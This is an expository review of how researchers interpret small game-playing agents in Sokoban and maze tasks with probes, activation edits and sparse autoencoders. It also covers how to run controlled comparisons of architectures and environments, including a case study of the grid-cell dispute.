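# Controlled comparisons of what makes game-playing agents interpretable: architecture and environment

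## The agents, the puzzles and the methods for reading them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its weights, which training fixed, and its activations, which it computes for each input. Much of this work concerns language models. A smaller part concerns agents, which are networks that choose actions in a game or another environment, and a few small game-playing agents now have unusually detailed explanations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) assigned meanings to 75 of the 96 hidden channels in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) changed one activation out of 32,768 and could often send a maze-solving agent to a spot they chose. Spies, Edwards and colleagues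 (*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, 2024) found internal features that represent single corridors in a maze solver of another design.

These agents are alike in many ways. Each sees the whole puzzle, the rules never vary, the world is a grid, and the network is small by current standards. Most are also convolutional, so their activations form a kind of map of the board. Any of these features might be the reason the explanations worked, and nobody yet knows which, so it is unclear how widely the methods will apply. If they worked mainly because of the map-like layout, for example, they may fail on an agent whose world has no map.

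### Learning from reward

The Sokoban agents and the convolutional maze agent learned by reinforcement learning. At each step the network receives an observation, either a picture or a symbolic copy of the board, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which may be zero or negative. An episode is one attempt at a puzzle, from the opening position to the solution or the time limit. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a mapping from the history of observations so far to a probability for each action. The network also outputs a value, its estimate of the reward still to come. Training makes an action more probable when the outcome is better than that estimate and less probable when it is worse.

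All these agents are model-free, meaning they get no simulator of the game for trying out moves and have no separate component that predicts the next position. If such an agent looks ahead, it must have learned to do so inside an ordinary network during training, which is why researchers want to examine the network's internals.

### Sokoban and the mazes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free, but the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the game as fully observable and deterministic, so the agent sees everything relevant and the same move in the same position always has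 the same result. Sokoban is still hard because it is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which no one knows an efficient general method.

The agents train on Boxoban, a collection of generated levels that Guez and colleagues released. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board whose outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. Levels in the "unfiltered" set come straight from the generator. For the "medium" set, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a small trained agent failed ten times, and they used a stronger agent to filter the "hard" set the same way. Both filtering agents belonged to the recurrent family described below, so "hard" means hard for that family, which matters when comparing it with another design on these levels.

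Two agents with the same architecture and the same game may not be equivalent, because their rewards and training can differ. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) set the reward at 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, with a penalty of 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Their evaluation episodes stop after 120 steps. Guez and colleagues list a step penalty of 0.01. Bush and colleagues trained for 250 million steps on a symbolic board, while Taufeeque and colleagues trained for about 2 billion steps on an image with one coloured pixel per square.

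The maze agents face two quite different tasks. One comes from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. A mouse moves up, down, left or right through a maze to reach a piece of cheese, and the mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The agent sees the full maze at each step as a 64×64-pixel image, so *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) classes the task as one without partial observability. *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (2021) calls the maze a forgiving environment because, unlike in Sokoban, the mouse can always recover from a wrong move. The agent that Mini and colleagues examined earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. During training the cheese always lay in the top-right 5×5 corner,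 but in the tests it could lie anywhere.

The other task presents the maze as text. It lists every open connection between neighbouring cells in random order, then the starting cell, the target cell and the path between them, one coordinate at a time. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained networks on solved examples solely to predict the next item. They describe the set-up as offline reinforcement learning with global observations. The network learns from recorded solutions and never tries a move itself. Unlike the Procgen mouse, which cannot enter a wall, the network can write a path that runs through one, and sometimes does.

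### What each network can carry

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the board and computes each square's new values from the values in its neighbourhood. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that keeps the board's layout. A residual network, or ResNet, stacks many such layers in blocks and adds each block's input to its output, which makes a deep network easier to train. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on Sokoban in 2024 has nine blocks and 3.07 million parameters. The maze agent of Mini and colleagues is of the same general type, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through this agent's network, the activations form 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, which preserve the layout of the 25×25 maze at a lower resolution.

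Each layer of a ResNet spreads information a little further from square to square, but the network carries nothing over from one move to the next. Identical observations therefore produce identical computations, and if the network has worked out half a route by its last layer, it must start again on the next move. Guez and colleagues describe this inability to store the intermediate steps of a plan over time as a limit of deep ResNets.

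The DRC, or Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, can. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, learned multipliers that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new material to write in. In a ConvLSTM that memory is itself a grid, with a list of numbers for each square, and convolutions compute the gates. DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times per move; each run is a tick. With three ticks, the update is

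s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

where s is the memory left over from the previous move, i is the encoded observation, f is one pass through the stack and s′ is the memory handed on to the next move. DRC(3,3), the version that most of the interpretability work concerns, thus performs nine layers of computation in sequence per move while storing the weights of only three. It has 1.29 million parameters. A 3×3 filter moves information one square at a time, so the nine layers move it at most nine squares per move. A shortcut called pool-and-inject adds to this: it computes the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds them back to every square.

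Because the DRC's memory persists, an experimenter can pause the game while the DRC keeps computing. During these thinking steps, the agent receives the same observation again and its chosen action has no effect. The extra steps would not help a ResNet, which has no persistent memory.

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, here mostly cell coordinates, so its activations are not laid out like the board. Each token has a vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. In the networks of Spies and colleagues, this vector has 512 entries. Tokens exchange information through attention, a learned weighting that lets each position draw on any earlier position in the sequence. Cells in opposite corners of a maze can therefore interact within one layer, but the network has to learn which cells are neighbours. Ivanitskiy and colleagues enter every coordinate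 as an unrelated symbol, so before training the cell (1,2) is no closer to (1,3) than to (6,6). The growing text serves as memory between moves. Each coordinate the network writes becomes part of its input, and later positions can use the activations computed at earlier ones.

### Reading activations and editing them

The simplest reading tool is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies the activations g by a weight vector w to get a score w·g, and it returns the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues train probes to predict whether a box will leave a given Sokoban square later in the episode, and in which direction. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Their smallest probe uses only the 32 activations at that square, so it has 32 × 5 = 160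 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. As a control, they train the same kind of probe on the raw board, because a concept that is equally easy to read from the input shows nothing about the network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues apply probes to text mazes and read the position of every wall from the vector of a single token. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

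Plain accuracy would flatter such probes. Suppose that boxes will leave six of the 64 squares of a level, with all four directions occurring among the six. A probe that answers "never" everywhere is right on 58 squares, or 91 percent, and has learned nothing. The F1 score corrects for this. For one answer, say "up", precision P is the share of the probe's "up" verdicts that are correct, recall R is the share of true "up" squares that it finds, and

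F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Bush and colleagues report the macro F1, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The lazy probe has an F1 of 0.95 on "never" and zero on each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.19.

To learn whether the network uses the information a probe decodes, researchers edit the activations, let the network finish its computation and watch what the agent does. In the maze edit that opened this section, Mini and colleagues set a single activation to +5.5 in a channel that tracks the cheese, at the point corresponding to another part of the maze, and the mouse often went there instead. They also swapped in activations recorded from a different maze, which has the advantage of giving the network values of a kind it normally produces.

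In Sokoban the edit usually goes through a probe. If p is the probe's vector for "up" and h the activations at a box's square, Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 replaced h with

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) · p / ‖p‖²

which is the smallest change that lifts the score for "up" to a chosen level α. They set the scores of the other answers to zero as well. The result they report is the fraction of cases in which the agent's action follows the edit. The strength α needs care: too low and nothing happens, too high and the agent starts to act at random.

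Probing requires researchers to choose in advance which concepts to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list of features and reconstructs the vector from that list, under a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Researchers use a longer list because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions, so that single activations mix several meanings. Spies and colleagues used four times as many features as the vector has entries, and in one of their two networks about 21 were active at a time. The features have no labels, so the researchers trained decision trees to tell which feature indicates which connection in the maze. One feature marked a passage between cells (1,2) and (1,3). When they switched it on for a maze with a wall there,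 the network wrote a path through the wall.

### Plans and searches

Much of the Sokoban work asks whether an agent plans, and the answer depends on what the word requires. Taufeeque and colleagues set a modest standard in 2024. A plan is a sequence of future actions. To say when a network represents one, they take the activations z at the present step, a hypothetical later state of the game s, the action a that the agent takes in that state, and a simple model m such as a linear probe. The network causally represents its plan if two conditions hold:

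- **Prediction.** The simple model can read the plan from the activations, so that m(z, s) agrees with a accurately enough, on average over later steps.
- **Causality.** A change to z changes the agent's later actions in the way that m would lead one to expect.

The definition includes the later state s because the probe's reading is conditional. At a given square, it indicates which way a box will leave if one gets there. Suppose the probe reads "right" at a square that a box will reach in ten moves. Prediction requires that the agent usually pushes the box right when it gets there. Causality requires that the box goes down after an edit that makes the probe read "down". Without the causality condition, the definition would include a probe that only detects the position of the walls and predicts the likely route from them.

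On their definition, an agent searches when it generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network could hold a causally represented plan without searching, for instance by extending one route from a box towards a target according to fixed habits. Evidence of search therefore has to include competing routes in the activations and a mechanism that ranks them. Accounts of the DRC have changed on this point. A 2024 finding, reported with low confidence, was that it does not search. In the 2025 account by Taufeeque and colleagues, routes grow from both boxes and targets, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones.

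Other papers define planning differently. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. This is stricter than requiring a causally represented plan, because the agent must also evaluate its plans. Guez and colleagues preferred a purely behavioural test, which doesn't involve examining the network. They looked for good performance on unfamiliar levels, learning from little data and improvement with extra thinking time. An agent could pass that test even if its activations were unreadable, so passing does not show that its plan can be read.

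### What the well-explained agents have in common

The upper rows of the table list what the main agents share, and the lower rows list how they differ. These differences occur together. The only agent with a hidden state is also the only one that plays Sokoban, and the transformers differ from the convolutional maze agent in input and training as well as architecture.

| Feature | Sokoban DRC(3,3) | Convolutional maze agent | Maze transformers |
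|---|---|---|---|
| Whole puzzle in view | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a list of connections |
| Same move, same result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grid world | 8×8 playable squares | Up to 25×25 | Up to 7×7 |
| Anything else that moves by itself | No | No | No |
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 3.5 million | 1.2 to 19.2 million |
| Activations laid out like the board | Yes, square for square | Yes, more coarsely | No |
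| Carried from move to move | Hidden state | Nothing | The text so far and its activations |
| Source of learning | Reward | Reward | Solved examples |

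## What a controlled comparison has to hold fixed

A controlled comparison changes one condition, holds the others fixed and measures the effect. The Sokoban DRC has a hidden state and the convolutional maze agent has none, but the two agents also play different games, receive the board in different formats and learned from different rewards. Any of these differences could affect how well researchers can explain each agent, so a gap between the two can't be credited to recurrence alone.

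### The causal claim

The factor is the condition the experimenter deliberately varies. Recurrence, for example, is a factor with two levels, recurrent and feedforward. The outcome is what the experimenter measures, such as the macro F1 of a probe for the agent's plan. A confound is another difference between the compared agents that could produce the same result.

A claim that recurrence makes an agent interpretable means that the agent's interpretability would have differed had this one condition differed. Nobody can observe that directly, because a network trained with recurrence cannot also have gone through the same training without it. Experimenters therefore compare averages. Let Y(1) be the outcome of a training run with the recurrent design and Y(0) the outcome with the feedforward design, everything else being equal. The effect is

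effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over many training runs. Researchers who train networks are better placed here than doctors who study patients, since they can assign any design to any run. The trouble starts when they compare agents that already exist and that other people built for other purposes.

Even on one game, a single condition can be hard to isolate. The Sokoban ResNet has more than twice as many parameters as the DRC(3,3), and the DRC also has a pool-and-inject shortcut. If a probe worked better on the DRC, that result would help someone choose between the two designs, but it would not show that recurrence caused the difference.

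An experimenter cannot equalise everything at once. Because the DRC(3,3) reuses its layers within a move, a feedforward network with the same number of similar layers would do a third of the sequential computation, and one with the same depth would store about three times as many weights. A careful study would therefore run both versions and check whether the result holds in both. An identical learning rate may suit only one of the designs, so it is usually fairer to give each design the same number of tuning attempts. Equal training time can also leave the agents with unequal skill, which is another confound.

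### Five agents in CoinRun

A bundled comparison changes several conditions at once. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five agents on ten levels of CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen set, and trained each for a million steps. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action, whereas PPO adjusts the policy directly. Two other agents, RND and ICM, receive a bonus reward for novelty. RND's bonus is a network's error in predicting the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and this error is large for unfamiliar frames. ICM's bonus is the error in predicting the next frame's features from the current frame and the action. The fifth agent, Transformer-RND, combines PPO and the RND bonus with a four-layer transformer after the convolutional layers.

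The table gives two of the scores. Coverage comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the image regions that influence a network's output. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points form tight, well-separated clusters.

| Agent | Novelty bonus | Transformer | Coverage (%) | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | No | 28.1 | 0.28 |
| PPO | None | No | 31.5 | 0.34 |
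| RND | RND | No | 33.0 | 0.39 |
| ICM | ICM | No | 37.6 | 0.46 |
| Transformer-RND | RND | Yes | 35.2 | 0.42 |

Pandev concludes that transformer architectures improve attention and abstraction, but Transformer-RND differs from PPO in both architecture and exploration bonus. Transformer-RND's silhouette score is 0.08 higher than PPO's. RND, which has the bonus but no transformer, scores 0.05 higher than PPO, so adding the transformer accounts for the other 0.03. ICM, which also has no transformer, has the highest score.

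The study's closest to a one-factor comparison is RND against Transformer-RND, but these two agents may also differ in rollout length, the number of steps an agent collects before each update. Pandev gives a rollout length of 256 for PPO and 512 for the transformer agent. The paper doesn't report how many times each agent was trained, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 0.03 exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. The study also has no transformer agent without the bonus, so it can't show whether the transformer would help an agent that explores in the ordinary way.

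### When an effect depends on the setting

Suppose that an experimenter trains feedforward and recurrent agents on a fully visible board and on an occluded one, where part of the board is hidden at each step. The outcome is a probe score between 0 and 1. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Invented scores | Visible board | Occluded board | Cost of occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
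| Recurrent | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Gain from recurrence | 0.02 | 0.30 | |

On the visible board, recurrence raises the score by 0.02. On the occluded board it raises the score by 0.30, as one might expect if the agent has to remember what it can no longer see. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another like this, the two factors interact, and the size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects:

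(0.70 − 0.40) − (0.86 − 0.84) = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28

Subtracting the other way round, by comparing the costs of occlusion, gives the same number: 0.44 − 0.16 = 0.28.

A study of visible boards alone would find that recurrence gives a gain of 0.02 and might conclude that it hardly matters. That conclusion would be correct for visible boards but badly wrong in general. More runs or better probes would not correct it, because the study would have no data on boards that are not fully visible. A comparison among the agents in the previous section's table has the same limitation, since they all see the whole puzzle.

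Averaging the gain over the two boards is little better. The average is 0.16, but no agent in the example shows a gain of that size. That average would also change if the experimenter hid more or less of the board.

The worst option is to compare agents that differ in both architecture and environment, which can easily happen when they come from separate papers. If one team studied a feedforward agent on a visible board (0.84) and another studied a recurrent agent on an occluded board (0.70), recurrence would appear to lower the score by 0.14, although in this example it raises the score on both boards.

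Some interactions are artefacts of the scale. A score close to its maximum has little room to rise, so a real benefit may look small. In the example, the feedforward agent's score on the visible board could still rise by 0.16, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the whole 0.28. It would be a serious worry if the scores were 0.98 and 0.99.

### Counting training runs

Two training runs of the same design start from different random weights and use different levels in a different order, so they produce different networks. A claim about a design therefore has to hold across runs, and the relevant sample size is the number of independently trained networks, each with its own seed.

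More episodes cannot substitute for more trained networks. Testing one recurrent network on 10,000 episodes measures that network precisely, but it doesn't show how a second one would have turned out. Refitting the probe ten times, or treating the 96 channels of a DRC as 96 separate observations, has the same problem, which statisticians call pseudoreplication.

A short calculation makes the difference plain. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true score between runs, τ the standard deviation between episodes within a run, n the number of runs and m the number of episodes per run. The standard error of the average, roughly the distance by which it typically misses the design's true average, is

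√(σ²/n + τ²/(nm))

If σ = 0.03 and τ = 0.30 (again, invented values), one run with 10,000 test episodes gives a standard error of 0.030. Ten runs with 1,000 episodes each use the same total number of episodes and give 0.010. With one run, the standard error cannot fall below 0.03, however many episodes the experimenter adds.

How many runs are enough? A common rough rule for comparing two designs is

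n = 16(σ/δ)² per arm

where an arm is one of the two designs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventions: a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of size δ when there is one. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7.

With σ = 0.03 and δ = 0.03, the rule gives 16 runs per arm, or 32 networks in all. Doubling δ to 0.06 quarters the number of runs, to four per arm, or eight networks in all. Even these numbers can require a lot of training. At the 2 billion steps that Taufeeque and colleagues used for their Sokoban agents, 32 networks would take 64 billion steps.

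When n is small, the rule gives too few runs because it treats σ as known. The experimenter has to estimate σ from the same few runs, so the usual t-test requires a larger difference for significance. With four runs per arm and δ = 0.06, the chance of detecting the difference is about 65 percent rather than 80. Six runs per arm would bring it safely above 80. A small pilot study also gives a poor estimate of σ. If three pilot runs suggest 0.03, the 95 percent interval for the true value extends from about half that figure to about six times it, even if the scores are normally distributed.

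Interactions take even more runs to detect. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes the noise of four averages instead of two, and an experimenter needs about 32(σ/δ)² runs in each of the four cells. For σ = 0.03, detecting an interaction of 0.06 would take roughly 32 networks in total, compared with eight for a simple difference of the same size. The invented interaction of 0.28 is large enough that a few runs per cell would reveal it.

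### Agents that choose their own data

Two image classifiers can train and test on exactly the same pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, because its actions affect what it sees next. Changing the architecture may therefore change how the agent behaves and which states it visits, both during training and in the test episodes used to measure interpretability.

The Sokoban probe for box movements could score differently on two agents even if their activations were equally informative about any one position. If an agent soon traps a box in a corner, the correct answer for that box's square is "never" for the rest of the episode. A more careful agent keeps its boxes moving, so the correct answers are more varied and harder to predict.

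The CoinRun study is an extreme case of this problem. Pandev computed the clustering scores from a separate network, a variational autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images, trained on frames that each agent had collected. The silhouette scores therefore describe the autoencoder's codes, not the agent's own representations, and they depend on which parts of the game the agent visited. An agent with disorderly activations could score well by visiting visually distinct scenes.

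Whether the change in visited states is a confound depends on the claim. A comparison may include the change if it tests whether choosing a recurrent design leads to a more interpretable agent, because the change results from the design. But it has to remove the change to test whether recurrent computation makes a plan easier to read in the same situation.

One remedy is to record a common set of episodes and run both networks on them. For a recurrent network, the recording has to contain the whole history up to each position, since the hidden state depends on it. However, an agent would never have reached some of the recorded positions by itself, and its activations there may be unusual. Reporting the score on both the common episodes and each agent's own episodes shows how much the choice of episodes affects it.

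Testing both designs on the same episodes doesn't remove the difference in their training experience. To remove that confound too, both designs would have to learn from the same recordings, as the maze transformers learn from solved examples. But the comparison would then no longer be about networks that learn by acting.

### The dispute over grid cells

Neuroscientists have already argued at length about what makes a readable pattern appear in a trained network. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain, and each one fires whenever the animal stands on any point of a hexagonal lattice. Biologists connect them with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Several groups trained recurrent networks to path-integrate, found units with grid-like activity and concluded that the navigation task gives rise to grid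 cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) give a full version of this account in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*.

In these experiments, a network receives a simulated animal's velocity at each step and must output the animal's position. The experimenter chooses whether this output is a pair of coordinates or the activity of a set of artificial place cells, each of which responds to one part of the arena. A place cell's response can be a plain bump (Gaussian) or a bump with a ring of inhibition around it (centre-surround).

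Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, suspected that the format of the training targets, rather than the task, produced the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser, output format and seed, among other settings. Their test was lenient, counting a network as possibly having grids if a single unit passed a threshold. Most of the networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. Training on coordinates or plain bump-shaped targets did not produce grids. Grids depended on a specific kind of centre-surround target, and the width chosen for that target set the spacing of the lattice. When the simulated place cells had varied widths and several fields each, as real ones do, the networks still learned their position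 but the grids disappeared.

The search concentrated on settings close to those that earlier papers had used successfully, so the proportion of networks with grids does not estimate a general probability. This bias favours grids, but it does not invalidate the main comparison. Changing the output format while holding the task fixed made grids appear or disappear while navigation stayed accurate, so training on path integration is not sufficient to produce grids.

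The experiments by Sorscher and colleagues in the 2023 article also suggest that the navigation task is not necessary for hexagonal patterns. They trained three architectures, one of them a feedforward network that does not path-integrate. In all three, broad place-cell targets gave square lattices. Centre-surround targets gave irregular patterns, or hexagonal ones when a constraint kept activity or connection weights from going negative.

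In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reply that the critics' sweep confirms their earlier theory, because grids appear where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere. The theory starts from the correlations between the target place cells. Centre-surround cells give one spatial frequency extra weight, and the non-negativity constraint then favours waves that combine into hexagons.

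Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, reply that such a theory is about targets, not navigation. They also tested it on a combination missing from the three conditions above, plain-bump targets with non-negative activity. For bump widths from 5 to 50 centimetres, the networks' grid scores were no higher than those of filtered random noise.

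The critics found that small changes in the width of the centre-surround target could abolish the grids, while the defenders found the grids robust. But their experiments differed in two ways, either of which could explain the disagreement. The critics tried widths from 8 to 20 centimetres in networks with 1,024 units, and the defenders tried widths from 11 to 13 centimetres in networks with 4,096. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their 8-to-20-centimetre sweep with 4,096 units and again found that the grids depended heavily on the width, which rules out network size as the explanation.

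Results also depend on the random seed. In one sweep of 1,086 runs with a related family of targets, Schaeffer and colleagues found a single run that surpassed the standard centre-surround benchmark. Two more runs with the same settings but different seeds did poorly. A team that had trained only the successful network would have reported a striking result. Training only a few networks can also miss a feature that the design can produce. If a design produces a feature in one run out of three, none of three runs will show it about 30 percent of the time.

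In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) find some merit on both sides. They do not consider the need for finely tuned parameters fatal, because the brain might use those parameters. They are more concerned that the centre-surround targets are unrealistic, since plain Gaussians describe real place cells better. They also restore a role for the task by looking at a different outcome, whether the hexagonal lattices of different units share an orientation. Networks that only have to encode position can develop hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain, where neighbouring grid cells share one orientation. A comparison would therefore find a clear effect of the task if it measured alignment, but little effect if it only counted hexagons.

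Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration, an encoding of position and biological constraints together produce grid cells robustly, although the exact set of necessary constraints remains unclear. They also acknowledge that two teams examined standard recurrent networks of this kind and found that units with striped activity, rather than the grid units, seemed to track position, and that the networks could path-integrate without their grid cells.

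## Interpretability as a measured outcome

In the grid-cell dispute, the effect of the task depended on which outcome researchers measured. "Interpretable" is a looser word than "hexagonal". A researcher who calls one agent more interpretable than another may mean any of five things:

- a simple probe can read a chosen concept from the agent's activations;
- an edit to those activations changes the agent's behaviour as the concept predicts;
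- a proposed mechanism accounts for a stated share of the behaviour;
- the explanation is short;
- a person who knows the explanation can predict what the agent will do in new episodes.

A probe's F1 score measures decoding, and the success rate of edits measures steering. An experimenter can measure how much of an agent's behaviour a mechanism explains by substituting the mechanism for part of the network and counting how often the agent still makes the same move. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with the output stage of the Sokoban DRC(3,3), where a layer of 256 units turns the final activations into a move. They replaced that layer with linear probes that read the next move at every square, plus a formula that combines the readings into one choice. On medium-difficulty levels, the replacement chose the same move as the original layer 77.9 percent of the time.

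Most individual moves can match even when whole solutions rarely do. If the disagreements were independent, a run of 30 moves, the median solution length on the training levels, would match throughout only about once in 1,800 runs. However, many disagreements do little harm because different orders of moves can reach the same position. The modified network still solved 221 of 486 publicly available levels no larger than its training boards.

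The replacement is also short. The layer it stands in for has 3,200 inputs and 256 units, which makes about 820,000 of the network's 1.29 million parameters, while the probes and the merging formula need a few hundred numbers at most. Length means little without the share, though. A full copy of the weights accounts for all of the behaviour and explains none of it, and "boxes go to the nearest target" is brief but often wrong. One way to combine the two is to add up the bits needed to state the explanation and the bits needed to correct its mistakes:

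total length = L(explanation) + L(behaviour, given the explanation)

Naming one of four moves takes 2 bits. If an explanation is right 77.9 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other three moves, correcting it takes about 1.1 bits per move. The explanation therefore saves about 0.9 bits per move, and over enough moves the total saving exceeds the number of bits needed to state the explanation.

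### Rankings that disagree

Bush and colleagues measured decoding and steering at each layer of their DRC(3,3). For steering, they built levels in which a box could take a short or a long route to a target, then edited the agent's memory to make it choose the long one. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The F1 column shows the average of the scores they list for the five possible answers.

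| Layer | Decoding box pushes (macro F1) | Steering with probe vectors (%) | Steering with random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Box pushes are easiest to read at layer 2 but easiest to change at layer 3. If two agents differed as these layers do, which one counted as more interpretable would depend on whether the measure was ease of reading or ease of changing. Similarly, in the nine-layer DRC(9,1), probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits worked far better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan accurately but only one of them changes it.

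Two steering tests can also give conflicting results. In Bush and colleagues' trials at layer 3, edits to the agent's route succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the box's route. Taufeeque and colleagues found the reverse order, with success rates of 7.1 percent for the agent's direction and 49.3 percent for the box's.

The two studies used the same architecture but different tests. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type, rotated and mirrored them to get 200, and blocked the short route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used levels from the hard Boxoban set and edited only the square where the box or agent stood at the time. They also defined the agent's direction by how it leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues used how it enters. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, so a steering score from one paper can't be used as a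 benchmark for an agent in another.

### How a score can favour one architecture

The width of a probe's input matters because a wide probe can combine information from neighboring squares that the network has not combined itself. When Bush and colleagues widened their probe from a single square to a 3×3 patch, its score on the raw board rose from 0.25 to 0.52. At layer 2 of the agent, the score rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because nearly all the information was already at the right square. Layer 1 gained more, from 0.87 to 0.94, so the gap between the two layers shrank to 0.01 without any change to the network.

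The effect of probe width can be larger. In Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC, a probe given the whole board explains at least 97.7 percent of the variance in the value estimate, while one given a single square at a time explains between 41.0 and 79.2 percent, depending on the layer. Narrow probes therefore favour networks that store information at the square it concerns, and a transformer has no such squares. Even on Sokoban, researchers have used probes of different widths for recurrent and feedforward networks.

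The choice of layer raises a similar problem. The DRC(9,1) represents box pushes robustly at layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own movements at layers 8 and 9, so always probing the last layer would understate how well it represents its plan for the boxes. Taking each network's best layer avoids this but favors deeper networks, because a nine-layer network has nine chances at a lucky score and a three-layer network has three. If the layers differed only by noise with standard deviation s, the best of nine would exceed the average by about 1.5s and the best of three by about 0.85s. Choosing the layer on one set of levels and scoring it on another removes that advantage.

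F1, like accuracy, depends on how common each answer is, so it can differ between agents that behave differently even when the probe works equally well on both. Imagine a probe that finds 90 percent of the squares where the correct answer is "up" and wrongly returns "up" on 1 percent of the rest. If "up" is correct on 2 percent of squares, the probe's F1 is 0.75. If another agent pushes its boxes along longer routes and "up" is correct on 4 percent, the F1 is 0.84. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately would show that neither had changed. F1 also depends on how it is averaged. Bush and colleagues give each answer equal weight, while Taufeeque and colleagues pool the predictions before computing F1, so their scores are not directly comparable.

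The right strength for an edit varies between networks. In the DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues had to multiply the probe vectors by four. Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the best strength for each concept and chose 10 for the agent's direction, 30 for the box's direction and 40 for the next box to move. A strength copied from one network to another may fail just because the second network's activations are larger. It is fairer to search the same range of strengths for every network, relative to the usual size of its activations, and to publish the success rate at each strength.

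The rule for counting a success can matter as much as the strength of the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the DRC often did not follow an edit that would have trapped a box, so they also report a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. This raises the success rate for boxes from 49.3 to 82.5 percent. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3 percent chance of success, would produce at least one success 87 percent of the time, so the higher rate is not by itself evidence that trapped boxes explain the failures.

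The concepts that researchers choose to probe for may suit one network better than another. Bush and colleagues chose concepts attached to single squares partly because the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. They also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes with 10,240 weights, reading the whole board, predicted those moves only a little better than probes on the raw observation, and Bush and colleagues rejected the idea for this agent. Another network might well store such a list, and researchers who tested it only with square-based concepts could wrongly conclude that it had no plan.

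A network may represent the concept being tested, but at an unexpected position. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some features for targets and boxes lay one square away from the object, so they had to score shifted versions to detect them. A study that allows such adjustments for one network has to allow them for every network it compares.

### Baselines, control tasks and description length

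The control probe that reads the raw board is a weak baseline. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, it receives seven numbers per square, while the probe that reads the DRC's memory receives 32. The memory at each square also contains information about neighbouring squares, because convolutions mix them, and even convolutions with random weights would do some of this mixing.

An untrained copy of the same architecture is therefore a useful second baseline. Its score shows what the architecture provides without training, and the difference between the trained and untrained scores estimates what learning added. The untrained copy has to process episodes that the trained agent played. If it played its own episodes, it would move almost at random, and the comparison would change the correct answers as well as the network.

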